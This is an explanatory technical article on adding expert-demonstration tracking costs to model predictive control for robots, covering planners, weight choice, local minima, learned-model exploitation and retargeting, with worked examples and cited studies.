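# Tracking an expert's demonstration in model-based control: what it helps, how its weights are set, and when it becomes a proxy

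## What is an expert tracking term, and what is it added to?

An expert tracking term is a cost that grows as a robot's planned motion differs more from a motion an expert has already produced. Engineers add it to the cost that describes the job, and a planning algorithm then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Engineers use this method in model-based control, where a controller predicts the results of actions before the robot takes them.

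Suppose a humanoid robot has to push a large box to a mark on the floor, and a person has demonstrated the push in front of a motion-capture system. The task only requires the box to reach the mark, but the recording also shows where the feet went, how far the torso leaned and where the hands touched the box. These details rarely matter in themselves, but they help choose among the many gaits and body parts a robot could use to push the box. Making that choice through hand-written rewards takes much trial and error, according to *PushMimic* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a Unitree G1 humanoid pushes a 10 kg box 3 m in 9 seconds.

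### Planning with a model

The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For the box task, these are the robot's joint angles, the position and orientation of the torso and of the box, and the velocities of all these. A model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It can be a physics simulator or a neural network trained on past data. A cost is a number assigned to states and actions that is low when things go well. A reward is a cost with the sign flipped, and which word a paper uses mostly depends on whether it comes from control engineering or machine learning.

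A planner uses the model to predict where a sequence of actions leads, adds up the cost over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), and picks the sequence with the lowest total. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats this while the robot moves:

1. Measure the current state of the robot and the box.
2. Take the plan left over from the previous round as a starting point.
3. Run candidate action sequences through the model and add up the cost of each over the horizon.
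4. Keep or compute a better plan.
5. Execute its first action, discard the rest as a commitment, and return to step 1.

The planner discards most of each plan because the box may have slid less than the model predicted, and the next measurement corrects for that. In *Predictive Sampling*, Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that a planner should usually improve its plan once per round and then measure again, since the problem will have changed by the time it could finish optimizing.

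Planners differ in how they carry out step 4. Some use gradients, computing how the total cost would change if each action changed slightly, then shifting the actions in the direction that lowers it. Most of the computation goes into the model's derivatives. At every time step, the simulator MuJoCo obtains them by slightly changing each state variable and each control in turn and rerunning the model. *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control* (2025) treats this procedure as a potential bottleneck.

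Other planners work by sampling candidate plans. Predictive sampling, the simplest method, makes noisy copies of the current plan, simulates them along with the original, and keeps the plan with the lowest cost. *MoRE* (2026) uses much the same loop with a learned model. The cross-entropy method keeps a small group of the lowest-cost samples and draws the next batch around them. *DynaRetarget* (Dhédin, Taouil and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,024 samples at a time and keeps about 3%. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the samples, with weights that fall exponentially as cost rises. *WestWorld* (2026) pairs MPPI with a learned model and a cost that depends on a reference state.

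The difference between gradient and sampling planners matters in box pushing because the robot has to make contact. Until the robot's hands reach the box, moving them slightly has no effect on it, so a gradient planner can't use the box's position to improve the plan. A batch of random plans may include one that touches the box. *Sumo* (Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with sampling: the search space grows with every joint and every extra step of horizon, and simulated rollouts of an unstable machine such as a legged robot tend to diverge. *GRASP* (2026) says gradient methods converge faster locally and aims to combine them with sampling.

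A tracking term is one way to get a humanoid to push a box, but a planner can also do it without a demonstration. In *Sumo*, a simulated G1 pushes a box using only a task cost. The planner sends commands to a walking policy that others had already trained, which handles balance and makes the search smaller.

### The combined objective

With a reference in hand, the planner minimises

$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\Big[\ell_{\text{task}}(x_k,u_k)+w\,(x_k-x_{\text{ref},k})^{\top}Q\,(x_k-x_{\text{ref},k})+u_k^{\top}R\,u_k\Big]+\ell_H(x_H)$$

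- $J$ is the total cost of one candidate plan, $H$ is the horizon, and $k$ counts the steps from the present, $k=0$.
- $x_k$ is the state that the model predicts for step $k$, and $u_k$ is the control (the action) at that step, for instance a target angle for every joint.
- $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the task objective. Here it could be the squared distance from the box to the mark.
- $x_{\text{ref},k}$ is the reference state for the same step, so $x_k-x_{\text{ref},k}$ is the tracking error, a column of numbers with one entry per state variable. The sign $\top$ turns the column into a row so that the product comes out as a single number.
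- $Q$ is a matrix of state weights, usually with nonzero numbers on its diagonal only.
- $w$ is the tracking weight, which sets how much the whole tracking term counts against the task.
- $R$ is a matrix that does for controls what $Q$ does for states. It makes large or violent actions expensive.
- $\ell_H$ is the terminal cost, a charge on the last predicted state that stands for everything after the horizon.

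When $Q$ is diagonal, the tracking term is a weighted sum of squared errors. Dhédin and colleagues, whose planner handles boxes with a simulated G1, put a weight of 40 on the position of the box and 5 on the position of the robot's base. A 10 cm error in the box's position therefore adds 40 × 0.1² = 0.4 to the term at each step, while the same error in the base's position adds 0.05. When the two conflict, the planner favors keeping the box close to its reference position, even if the base moves further from its own.

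$w$ and $Q$ overlap, because doubling $w$ and halving every entry of $Q$ changes nothing. Many papers write no $w$ at all. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) uses only $Q$ and $R$ in the tracking part of its walking planner, and measures the controls against reference controls $u_{\text{ref}}$ instead of against zero. Keeping $w$ separate is still useful because an engineer has to choose both how much the demonstration as a whole should count and which parts of it matter. With $w=0$, the demonstration has no effect on the plan. With a very large $w$, the robot reproduces the recorded push as closely as physics allows, even if the box misses the mark on the floor.

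The index $k$ also ties each point of the reference to a specific time. A robot that copies the push perfectly but half a second late is therefore penalized for an error at every step of the motion.

### The bounded form in learned controllers

Much of the evidence about tracking comes from learned policies, which do no planning when they run. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses straight to an action, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to collect reward. Tracking usually enters that reward in a bounded form:

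$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $e$ is the size of the error in one tracked quantity and $\sigma$ is a width in the same units. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0. Zhuang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.12 m for the position of the box, so a box 6 cm off still earns 78% of the maximum, one 12 cm off earns 37%, and one 24 cm off earns less than 2%.

$\sigma$ sets the scale on which errors matter. For small errors the formula is close to $1-e^2/\sigma^2$, which is equivalent to the quadratic cost with a state weight of $1/\sigma^2$, about 69 in this case. The quadratic penalty grows steeper as the box moves away from the reference, while the bounded reward flattens, so a policy whose box is half a metre off gains almost nothing by reducing that error by 10 cm. A small $\sigma$ rewards precision but gives an untrained policy little signal to improve,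 while a large $\sigma$ provides a signal further from the reference but barely distinguishes a good push from a sloppy one. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe $\sigma$ in *BeyondMimic* as a nominal error that they set empirically.

Howell and colleagues show how to convert one form to the other. Their software can apply an exponential transformation with a risk parameter to any cost, and when the parameter is −1, a quadratic cost becomes one minus a bounded reward of this kind. They interpret the bounded form as risk-seeking, which makes sense because once the error is large, further error adds little to the cost. *DynaRetarget* and *PushMimic* both use mostly quadratic costs in their planners and bounded rewards for the policies trained afterwards, so a weight from one stage does not carry over to the other.

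### Three designs that people confuse

Tracking can be the whole objective. The planner in *DynaRetarget* penalizes the robot's errors, the box's errors and collisions, but has no term for a destination. The box reaches the mark because the reference box did. *BeyondMimic* trains its policies in the same way. Its "task reward" consists entirely of tracking errors, so the name can mislead. The distinction between tracking and task terms is a little less clear when the tracked state includes the box. Zhuang and colleagues reasonably say that their box terms encode the task, since a box that follows its reference path ends up where it should. The terms for the torso and the feet have no such link to the goal.

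A tracking term can also be added to a separate task objective, as in the equation above. This is the only design in which $w$ sets a trade-off between tracking and another objective. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026) gives a planner a $Q$-weighted penalty for leaving a path derived from a slow expert, and a reward for progress along that path. The planner sets its own pace instead of following the expert's timing, so the robot can finish sooner than the expert did. Liao and colleagues mention earlier learned controllers for four-legged goalkeeping and two-legged jumping that were trained on both a tracking reward and a task reward.

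Copying the expert's actions is different, and researchers usually call it behaviour cloning. The learner fits a function from the expert's states to the expert's actions, with no penalty on where those actions lead. A motion-capture recording of a person cannot support this directly, because it contains no commands for the robot's motors. Those commands have to come from someone driving the robot by remote control or from a working controller. *BeyondMimic* does the latter in its second stage, training a generative model on the states and actions of its own tracking policies.

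Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the expert was trying to achieve, which none of these designs does. It treats the cost function as unknown and the demonstration as evidence about it. A robot that inferred that the goal was to put the box on the mark could do so without copying the human's gait at all.

Reward shaping means adding reward or cost to the task objective to make a good solution easier to find. A tracking term added to a task cost is a kind of reward shaping, but it usually lacks the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged.

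A proxy is a quantity that engineers optimise in place of the task objective because it is easier to measure or optimise. Tracking error is a proxy when it is the whole objective, and achieving low tracking error while failing at the task is a case of reward hacking.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) write in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* that the tracking objective in optimal control is usually "decoupled from" the high-level task. When Dhédin and colleagues test their learned policies, they judge success by where the object is, because a policy may keep imitating the body motion after it has lost the object.

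### Where references come from, and why a robot may be unable to follow them

Most human references come from motion capture or video. A teleoperator can also record a reference on the robot itself, and software can generate one. The "demonstration" in *PushMimic* comes from a model that generates human movement, and Zhuang and colleagues constructed the box's path from the position of the leading hand. The expert can also be an offline optimiser. Song and colleagues use minimum-time drone trajectories as references, which take hours to compute, far too long for a controller in flight.

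A human reference has to go through retargeting, which converts a person's movement into joint angles for a robot. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles to this conversion, including differences in bone lengths, joint ranges, mass distribution and the way muscles and motors produce force. In the converted motion, feet often slide or sink into the ground, or limbs pass through the body. On some sequences, one widely used method left the robot floating 30 cm or more above the floor. Newer methods have reduced these faults but not eliminated them. *ReActor* (2026) still found ground-contact artefacts in the output of both methods it used for comparison, one of which was developed by Araújo and colleagues.

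The problem is worse when the robot handles an object. Dhédin and colleagues worked with 285 retargeted motions of a G1 handling a box, and report that many had missing contacts, penetrations or sudden jumps. If the reference hands stop short of the box, a robot that matches them exactly never touches the box, so it can't move it as the reference does. No plan can then bring every error to zero, and the state weights determine which errors remain. A common fix is to run a tracking planner in a simulator beforehand and use its physically possible output as the new reference. The planner in *DynaRetarget* does this with a horizon that lengthens until it covers the whole motion. On these motions, it kept the box close to its reference path in 77% of cases, against 38% for an MPC method with a short horizon.

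A reference that suits the situation it was recorded in can also be wrong for a different one. When Zhuang and colleagues re-planned their level-ground push for a 15° ramp, with the same 10 kg box, the torso's average forward pitch rose from 34.7° to 51.3°. They then trained policies over a range of slopes and box masses. Policies that tracked the re-planned motions delivered the box in 88.8% of simulated pushes, compared with 57.8% for policies that tracked the level-ground motion, only tilted to match the ramp.

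A reference trajectory from an optimiser is guaranteed to obey only the physics of the optimiser's model. A minimum-time drone trajectory also uses all the available thrust, which leaves little to correct a deviation. Song and colleagues tested an MPC controller that tracked such a trajectory in simulation. When they kept the planning model but added a delay and some variation in thrust and drag, the controller completed 44% of runs. With a more realistic aerodynamic model, it completed none.

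## Why does a tracking term make planning easier?

A tracking term can help because real planners have milliseconds to choose a plan, look only a short way ahead, and often rely on a model that is wrong in places. The term adds curvature to the cost, which can remove local minima. It also adds a cost at every step, even if the task gives a reward only at the end. It narrows the region that a sampling planner has to search, and it can keep the plan in states where a learned model is accurate. A planner with a perfect model and unlimited computing time would not need an expert, because it would find the best plan from the task objective alone, and a tracking term could only pull it away from that plan.

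### Curvature and local minima

A local minimum is a plan that gets worse with every small change, even though a very different plan would be better. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side and its current plan goes right, no series of small improvements will make it go left, because the plans in between run into the pillar.

A single number $x$ in place of a plan is enough to show the problem. Let the task cost be

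$$f(x)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3x$$

This curve has two valleys. The better one has its lowest point near $x=-1.04$ and the worse one near $x=0.96$, with a hill between them at about $x=0.08$. A planner that only moves downhill and starts to the right of the hill stops near $x=0.96$, where the cost is 0.60 higher than at the bottom of the better valley. The second derivative is $12x^2-4$, which falls to −4 at $x=0$, and this negative curvature separates the valleys.

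Adding a tracking term $w(x-r)^2$, with $r$ as the expert's value, raises the second derivative by $2w$ everywhere. The sum is then $12x^2-4+2w$, which is never negative once $w$ reaches 2. A function whose second derivative is never negative is convex, so it has no local minimum other than its lowest point. At exactly $w=2$ the linear terms cancel when we set the slope to zero, which leaves $4x^3+0.3-4r=0$, or

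$$x=\sqrt[3]{r-0.075}$$

The planner now reaches this point from any start. The task loss below is the amount by which $f$ exceeds its best possible value.

| Reference $r$ | Single minimum with $w=2$ | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0 | −0.42 | 0.85 |
| +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Convexity makes the minimum easy to find, but its location depends on the expert. An expert at −0.8 leads the planner to the right valley with a small loss in performance, which an engineer could recover by removing the term at the end. An expert at +0.8 leads it just as reliably to the wrong valley. The middle row is the worst of the three because an expert near the top of the hill leaves the planner on a slope.

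This guarantee is weaker for a real robot. The tracking term is quadratic in the states, but the planner chooses actions. If the states depend linearly on the actions, the term stays convex in the actions, and it adds curvature only in directions that move a state with a nonzero weight in $Q$. Contact makes the dependence nonlinear. *GRASP*, which plans robot motions that follow human demonstrations, notes that the cost of a simulated run is nonsmooth even with a simple tracking loss, because a slight change in the controls can make or break a contact. In the box task, the box's position gives no slope before contact, but the error in the hands' positions does, and it leads the hands to where the demonstrator's hands were. So the term can remove some bad minima in such a task, but no value of $w$ is certain to remove them all.

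### Fixed and moving references

Optimisation software often uses a term that looks the same but has a different effect. Instead of an expert's value, the reference is the planner's own last solution, reset after every round:

$$x_{k+1}=\arg\min_x\;\big[f(x)+w\,(x-x_k)^2\big]$$

Here $k$ counts rounds of optimisation. This is a proximal term. A trust region has a similar effect, but sets a hard limit on how far the solution may move in each round.

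With $w=2$ and a start at −0.8, the rounds give −0.96, −1.01, −1.03 and so on, approaching the task's true optimum of −1.04. The penalty no longer shifts the solution at convergence because $x_{k+1}$ equals $x_k$, so the penalty and its slope are both zero and only $f$ remains. With a fixed expert at −0.8, the planner would have stayed at −0.96 however long it ran.

From a start at +0.8, however, the rounds give 0.90, 0.94, 0.95 and settle at 0.96, in the wrong valley. A moving reference steadies the search without biasing the result, but it contains no information about which valley is better. Only a fixed reference can add that information from outside, and it also biases the result. Engineers are right that a proximal term is harmless, but that isn't evidence that an expert tracking term is harmless too.

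### A cost at every step

Suppose the cost in the box task is 1 until the box stands on the mark and 0 afterwards, and the push takes 9 seconds. A planner with a one-second horizon computes the same cost for every plan during the first eight seconds, so the cost doesn't favour walking to the box over standing still. A tracking term adds an error at each step that the planner can reduce immediately.

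A jump in *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (Schramm, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows the horizon limit. The researchers set a target height for a later moment and gave the four-legged robot no demonstration. The robot began to crouch only when that moment came within the planning horizon. The horizon was long enough to prepare this jump, but when a task needs more preparation than the horizon covers, the planner needs information from another source.

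Tamar, Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Learning from the Hindsight Plan*, using references from a longer plan instead of an expert. In their simplest task, a simulated particle had to pass through an opening between obstacles. An MPC controller with a 10-step horizon drove it straight toward the goal, into an obstacle, and then along the obstacle until it came free. After each attempt, they replanned offline with a 30-step horizon. They then trained a small neural network to shift the goal position in the cost, depending on the current state, until the 10-step planner chose nearly the same actions as the 30-step one. After five episodes, the shifted goals worked as waypoints, and the particle went to the opening first.

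Expanding the tracking term gives $wx^2-2wrx+wr^2$, where the squared part adds curvature and the linear part pulls towards $r$. Most tracking studies cannot separate these two effects, but the design of Tamar and colleagues does, because their network supplies only a linear part. Their planner also uses a linear model and a quadratic cost in each round, so the problem it solves is already convex. Any improvement must come from the information the waypoints add from beyond the horizon.

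The clearest result comes from a simulated arm that inserts an oblong peg into a matching hole. The task cost gave target positions for only two points on the gripper, which left the peg free to rotate, so the plain planner succeeded only when random noise in the controls turned the peg the right way. It succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, while the planner with waypoints succeeded in 8 of 10 after six episodes of learning. With so few trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The comparison without noise is stronger evidence. The plain planner failed, while the planner with waypoints succeeded because it had learned the right orientation from runs in which noise had turned the peg correctly.

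Waypoints can also lead the planner to the wrong place. Tamar and colleagues found that this often happened early in training, so they switched the shaping off during a run if the planner had settled at the shifted goal while the original cost was still high. They also waited for several successful runs before they started learning, so the method does little for a planner that never succeeds.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives more recent evidence that the cost signal can limit planning. Its planners use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change. With the original cost, success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. With the same model and a learned cost that measures progress towards the goal in time, success was 98% at both distances. The ranking reversed with a less accurate model,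 where the learned cost reached only 34% and a plain distance cost reached 70%, because the predicted states had drifted away from anything the learned cost had been trained on. A signal at every step therefore helps only if it is still correct in the states the planner predicts.

### A smaller region to search

Sampling planners don't need a slope, but some of their random plans have to be good. Suppose a plan consists of 20 numbers, and each has to fall in the correct half of its range. About one random plan in a million qualifies. If a demonstration lets the engineer cut each range to 60% of its width while keeping the correct half, about one in 38 qualifies.

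A tracking cost only partly guides the search towards the demonstration. It ranks the samples, so a planner such as the cross-entropy method will move towards the reference from batch to batch, but the engineer still chooses where to centre the first batch. Many planners therefore use the demonstration both in the cost and as the centre of the search.

*GRASP* does both. It writes every plan as a set of offsets from the reference's joint targets and draws the first offsets from a normal distribution centred on zero. The typical offset is about 1 cm for the position of a hand and 0.1 radians for a finger joint. For a pair of robot hands, one planning window has up to 15 points in time on 56 control channels, or 840 numbers, so a search without a good centre would have little chance of finding a good plan. The distribution acts as a soft tracking term, since its negative logarithm is a quadratic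 penalty on the offsets. After the first window, *GRASP* centres a full search on the unexecuted part of its previous plan, with up to four times the spread towards the end, where that plan is least informative. The centre of the search therefore changes between windows, but the cost still measures the distance to the fixed human recording.

With 1,024 samples, this planner reproduced 1,254 of 1,352 two-handed demonstrations in simulation, or 92.8%. Success meant an average object error below 10 cm in position and 0.5 radians in rotation. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 81.0%, and converting the human motion to joint angles without any physics reached 28.6%. With 2,000 samples and the same settings, *GRASP* reached at least 92% on each of three robot hands.

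The number of samples made little difference to success, which was 93.1% with 512, 92.8% with 1,024 and 94.2% with 2,000. We would expect this if the reference had already put the search close to a solution. The median run took 31 minutes with 512 samples and 57 minutes with 2,000, for clips averaging 8 seconds, so the method is a tool for preparing motions offline.

None of this measures what tracking contributes, because tracking is the whole objective in *GRASP*, so there is no version without it. The paper's ablation tests a different kind of guidance. *GRASP* fits a smooth surface to the costs of past samples and uses its slope to choose new ones. On a pushing task with changing contacts and no human demonstration, the planner solved 11 of 11 runs with this guidance. A version that proposed changes at random solved 1 of 11, and a parallel form of MPPI solved none. The guided search also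 took longer, at 354 seconds compared with 71 for the random version and 2 for MPPI. The result shows how much a sampling planner gains from slope information, whether or not an expert is involved.

*GRASP* also reports that pen-spinning policies averaged a reward of 45.9 when trained on the planner's output and 21.7 when trained on the original converted motion. The pen's position error halved to about 1 cm, but its angle error rose slightly. The experiment trained one policy per condition with a single random seed, so the exact ratio between the rewards deserves little weight.

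The direct evidence that the starting point matters comes from navigation. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that starts from a plan predicted by a trained network. Replacing that plan with zeros, and changing nothing else, drastically reduced performance over 30 runs. But the network had learned its cost weights together with its starting plans, so the test used the weights without the plans they were learned with, and it probably overstates the value of a good start in general.

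### Staying where a learned model is accurate

With a learned model, the predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus an error, so choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose errors make that prediction too low. This is usually called model exploitation, and choosing the minimum over a large set of plans is enough to cause it.

A short calculation shows what limits the damage. Let $J(p)$ be the true cost of plan $p$, $\hat J(p)$ the predicted cost, and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between the two over all the plans the planner considers. If $\hat p$ is the plan it picks and $p^*$ the truly best one in the set, then

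$$J(\hat p)\;\le\;\hat J(\hat p)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat J(p^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;J(p^*)+2\varepsilon$$

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind and concludes that a low average error on the training data does not ensure good control, because the largest gap among the plans under consideration is what matters. Leaving out strange plans can shrink $\varepsilon$, but it can also exclude the best plan, which is another form of the tracking term's bias.

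Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, used a gradient planner with a learned model to control a simulated chemical reactor. The planner proposed abrupt valve movements that drove the pressure past its limit, and the outcome differed widely from the prediction. To penalize unfamiliar trajectories, they trained a second network to remove noise from recorded ones. Such a network changes a familiar trajectory very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty.

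On a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967. The spread was around 3,000 in both cases, so this gain alone is not convincing. The penalty helped a gradient planner much more. The planner failed completely without the penalty, driving the simulator into unstable states, but achieved a return of 12,796 with it. On a simple cart-and-pole task the penalty made no noticeable difference, because the model was already accurate wherever the planner went.

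Stronger optimisation can therefore do harm, as Boney and colleagues point out. Chen (2026) gives a small example in *When More Planning Hurts*. A planner for a simulated pushing task received 4, 8 or 12 improvement steps at a single decision, while everything else stayed fixed. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In one case, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3, but a success turned into a failure. All the changes came from one of the eight scenes, and Chen leaves open whether errors in the model caused them.

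Unfamiliar states turn out to be only part of the explanation. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the gap between predicted and true distance to the goal while a planner was working. On a maze task, the gap grew steadily for a gradient planner and stayed near zero for the cross-entropy method. They tried two remedies:

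- They ran the planner's own plans in the true simulator and added the results to the training data. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but it did not change on two other tasks, and the gap in the maze did not shrink.
- They retrained the model on inputs altered to increase its error, which smoothed the predicted cost. Success in the maze rose to 98%, and it also rose by 16 percentage points on each of the other two tasks.

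This suggests that gradient planners go wrong with a learned model partly because the model creates false local minima in the cost. A tracking term might then help by adding curvature to the cost, as well as by keeping the plan near states the model was trained on, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test a tracking term.

None of these planners follows an expert's trajectory, so they support staying near the data more than they support expert tracking. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a cost on the final predicted state alone does not limit how far the actions or intermediate states depart from the training data. The closest method to tracking an expert reference is in *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its planner takes over from a trained robot policy when the policy stops making progress, and searches around the action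 the policy has just proposed. It varies that action only along the 13 of 60 directions that account for nearly all the variation in recorded behaviour. Crosby and colleagues state that this reduces model exploitation without eliminating it. Success on ten simulated tasks rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, but that result is for the whole system, including the monitor that decides when to step in.

A tracking term keeps a plan close to one expert trajectory, while the penalty of Boney and colleagues keeps it close to the training data as a whole. The two have a similar effect if the model was trained on motions like the expert's. But if the reference is a recording of a human motion that the robot has never performed, close tracking can take the plan into states the model wasn't trained on, which makes the planner more likely to exploit the model's errors.

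### What planners achieve without a demonstration

Schramm and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a reference is often unnecessary. Their planner is a form of MPPI that uses a physics simulator and as few as 30 samples per iteration. It made a real Unitree Go2, a 16 kg four-legged robot, stand, walk and jump to 0.55 m. In simulation, the robot changed from a trot to a gallop when they raised the commanded speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s, although nobody had specified either gait. Also in simulation, the planner found a backflip from a raised platform, a handstand held for about a second, and a walking gait for the G1 humanoid.

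"Reference-free" here means without a recorded motion, a gait pattern or a schedule of contacts. The cost still had hand-set targets for the height and orientation of the body, a neutral joint posture, the contact forces, and the distance to cover by the end of the horizon. The backflip came from a target pitch of 180° at the highest point. Schramm and colleagues also changed the weights between tasks, with 100 on body height for walking and 1 for jumping. The neutral-posture target, which they switched off for walking, is itself a tracking term with a constant reference.

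Without a reference, the planner also had to look further ahead to tell a stable gait from a fall. It used a horizon of 0.9 seconds, while planners that follow a gait reference can manage with 0.4. The way it drew its samples mattered just as much. When Schramm and colleagues described each joint's motion by a smooth curve with both position and velocity set at a few points, the robot walked in all ten test runs. It walked in six with simpler cubic curves and in none with quadratic curves. The humanoid needed 70 samples, too many for real time.

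These tasks involve no objects, so they don't show how well the method would handle the box. In *Sumo*, a humanoid pushed a box without a demonstration, but it had a ready-made walking policy to keep it upright. Schramm and colleagues also acknowledge that the motions their method produces are not always smooth or efficient, and suggest using them as starting points for other solvers, much as *GRASP* uses a human recording.

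## How far does the term move the best plan?

The shift depends on the tracking weight and on how far the expert is from the best plan for the task. Suppose the best speed for a car through a corner is $g=10$ m/s, an expert drove it at $r=8$ m/s, and the task cost is the squared difference from the best speed. With a tracking term, the planner minimises

$$(x-g)^2+w(x-r)^2$$

The slope is zero where $(x-g)+w(x-r)=0$, so the planner chooses

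$$x=\frac{g+wr}{1+w}$$

This is a weighted average of the best speed and the expert's speed. The resulting task loss is

$$(x-g)^2=\left(\frac{w}{1+w}\right)^2(g-r)^2$$

| Tracking weight $w$ | Chosen speed (m/s) | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.82 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 8.18 | 3.31 |

A small weight adds little loss because the loss grows with the square of the weight. At $w=0.1$ the planner moves 9% of the way to the expert's speed, but its loss is less than 1% of the loss of 4 it would get from copying the expert outright. The loss also grows with the square of the gap between the expert's speed and the optimum, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. If the expert drove at exactly 10 m/s, the term would add no loss at any weight.

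Whether a weight counts as small depends on how sharply the task cost rises away from its minimum. If the task cost is $a(x-g)^2$, the loss becomes

$$a\left(\frac{w}{a+w}\right)^2(g-r)^2$$

With $w=1$ and the same gap of 2, this is 0.04 for $a=100$, 1 for $a=1$, and 0.04 for $a=0.01$. In the box task, the final position of the box has a large $a$, so the expert's demonstration barely changes it. The lean of the torso has a small $a$, so the planner copies the expert almost exactly, but the task cost barely rises. The increase is greatest between these extremes, where $a$ equals $w$. A weight large enough to make the cost convex may well fall in that range.

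The square law also assumes that the plan shifts gradually, which it doesn't if there are two separate routes. Suppose going left round a pillar has a task cost 0.6 lower than going right. The expert went right, so the left route has a tracking cost of 3 and the right route has none. The planner goes left for any $w$ below 0.2. Above that it goes right, and the task loss jumps from 0 to 0.6.

A cruder bound covers both cases. Let $f(p)$ be the task cost of a plan $p$ and $T(p)$ its tracking cost before weighting. If $p_w$ is the plan with the lowest combined cost and $p^*$ the best plan for the task, then $f(p_w)+wT(p_w)\le f(p^*)+wT(p^*)$, and therefore

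$$f(p_w)-f(p^*)\;\le\;w\,T(p^*)$$

The loss is at most the weight times the tracking cost of the best plan. This bound holds for costs of any shape, as long as the tracking cost is never negative, the model is correct, and the planner finds the true minimum.

### Which gaps grow along a trajectory

Over a whole trajectory, $g$ and $r$ are sequences of states, and the losses add up over the steps. As the robot moves, some gaps between $g$ and $r$ stay the same size, some shrink, and some grow.

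A suboptimal expert causes a persistent gap. If the expert is a driver who brakes too early at every corner, the gap is no wider on the tenth lap than on the first. The total loss still rises with every lap because the planner repeats the same mistake.

A difference in bodies, such as arms shorter than the demonstrator's, usually has a similar effect. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, review the case where the target is a fixed state that the system cannot hold. Under suitable conditions and with a long enough horizon, an MPC controller settles close to the steady state nearest the target, and the error stops changing. "Nearest" here means having the lowest tracking cost, so that state isn't necessarily a good one for the task.

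The gap caused by a new starting state often fades. A robot that begins half a metre to the left of where the demonstrator stood can walk back to the recorded path. For linear systems, *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) gives a sharp condition for recovery: the total cost is finite from every starting error if the part of the state that the controls cannot influence dies out on its own. If an error in that part is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, its sizes over all steps add up to 10 times the initial error. If it never shrinks, the sum is infinite, whatever the controller does. Even where recovery is possible, returning to the reference quickly may be a poor plan, because the best route from the new start may join the old one much later or not at all.

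The gap between the demonstration and the best plan is most likely to grow when their timing differs. In the 9-second push over 3 m, a robot that starts half a second late but keeps the same average speed stays about 17 cm behind. But if the best speed for that robot is 10% lower, the gap grows throughout the push and reaches 30 cm at the end. The quadratic tracking cost then grows with the square of the elapsed time and favors faster motion more and more strongly. Path-following MPC, which Köhler and colleagues also review, avoids this by letting the planner choose its speed along the path, as in *Expert-Play Contouring Control*.

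### Tracking MPC and economic MPC

Control engineers have studied the two extremes, all tracking and no tracking, mostly for chemical plants and buildings. *A comparative study of model approximation methods applied to economic MPC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual tracking design as two layers. An optimiser finds the steady state with the best economic performance, and an MPC controller then tracks that state. Economic MPC merges the two layers and directly minimises the running cost, such as energy use, over the horizon.

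Tracking and economic controllers behave differently whenever the system is away from the steady state. If a building is too warm on a winter evening, for example, the heating can stay off for an hour. A tracking controller penalizes the extra warmth as much as an equal shortfall below the target, while an economic controller accounts for the energy saved.

Köhler and colleagues state a guarantee for economic MPC. Let $\ell_e$ be the economic cost of one step and $\bar\ell_e$ the lowest value it can take at a steady state that respects the constraints. The guarantee assumes that:

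- the model is exact, and the model and the cost are continuous;
- the permitted states and controls form a closed and bounded set;
- every plan ends in a terminal set, where a known backup controller $\kappa$ can keep the system without breaking a constraint;
- the terminal cost $V$ satisfies $V(x^+)-V(x)\le-\ell_e(x,\kappa(x))+\bar\ell_e$ in that set, where $x^+$ is the state that follows $x$ under the backup controller;
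- a plan that meets all the constraints exists at the start.

The controller's long-run average cost is then at most $\bar\ell_e$:

$$\limsup_{K\to\infty}\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ell_e(x(t),u(t))\;\le\;\bar\ell_e$$

The simplest way to satisfy the conditions on the terminal set and cost is to make every plan end exactly at the best steady state, with no terminal cost. The reason for the result is then easy to follow. After executing one step, the planner could keep the rest of its old plan and add one step of waiting at the steady state. This costs the old total, minus the step it has just paid for, plus $\bar\ell_e$. The new best plan costs no more, so

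$$J(t+1)\le J(t)-\ell_e(x(t),u(t))+\bar\ell_e$$

where $J(t)$ is the cost of the best plan at time $t$. Adding this up over $K$ steps and dividing by $K$ gives an average of at most $\bar\ell_e+(J(0)-J(K))/K$. The last term vanishes as $K$ grows because $J$ is bounded.

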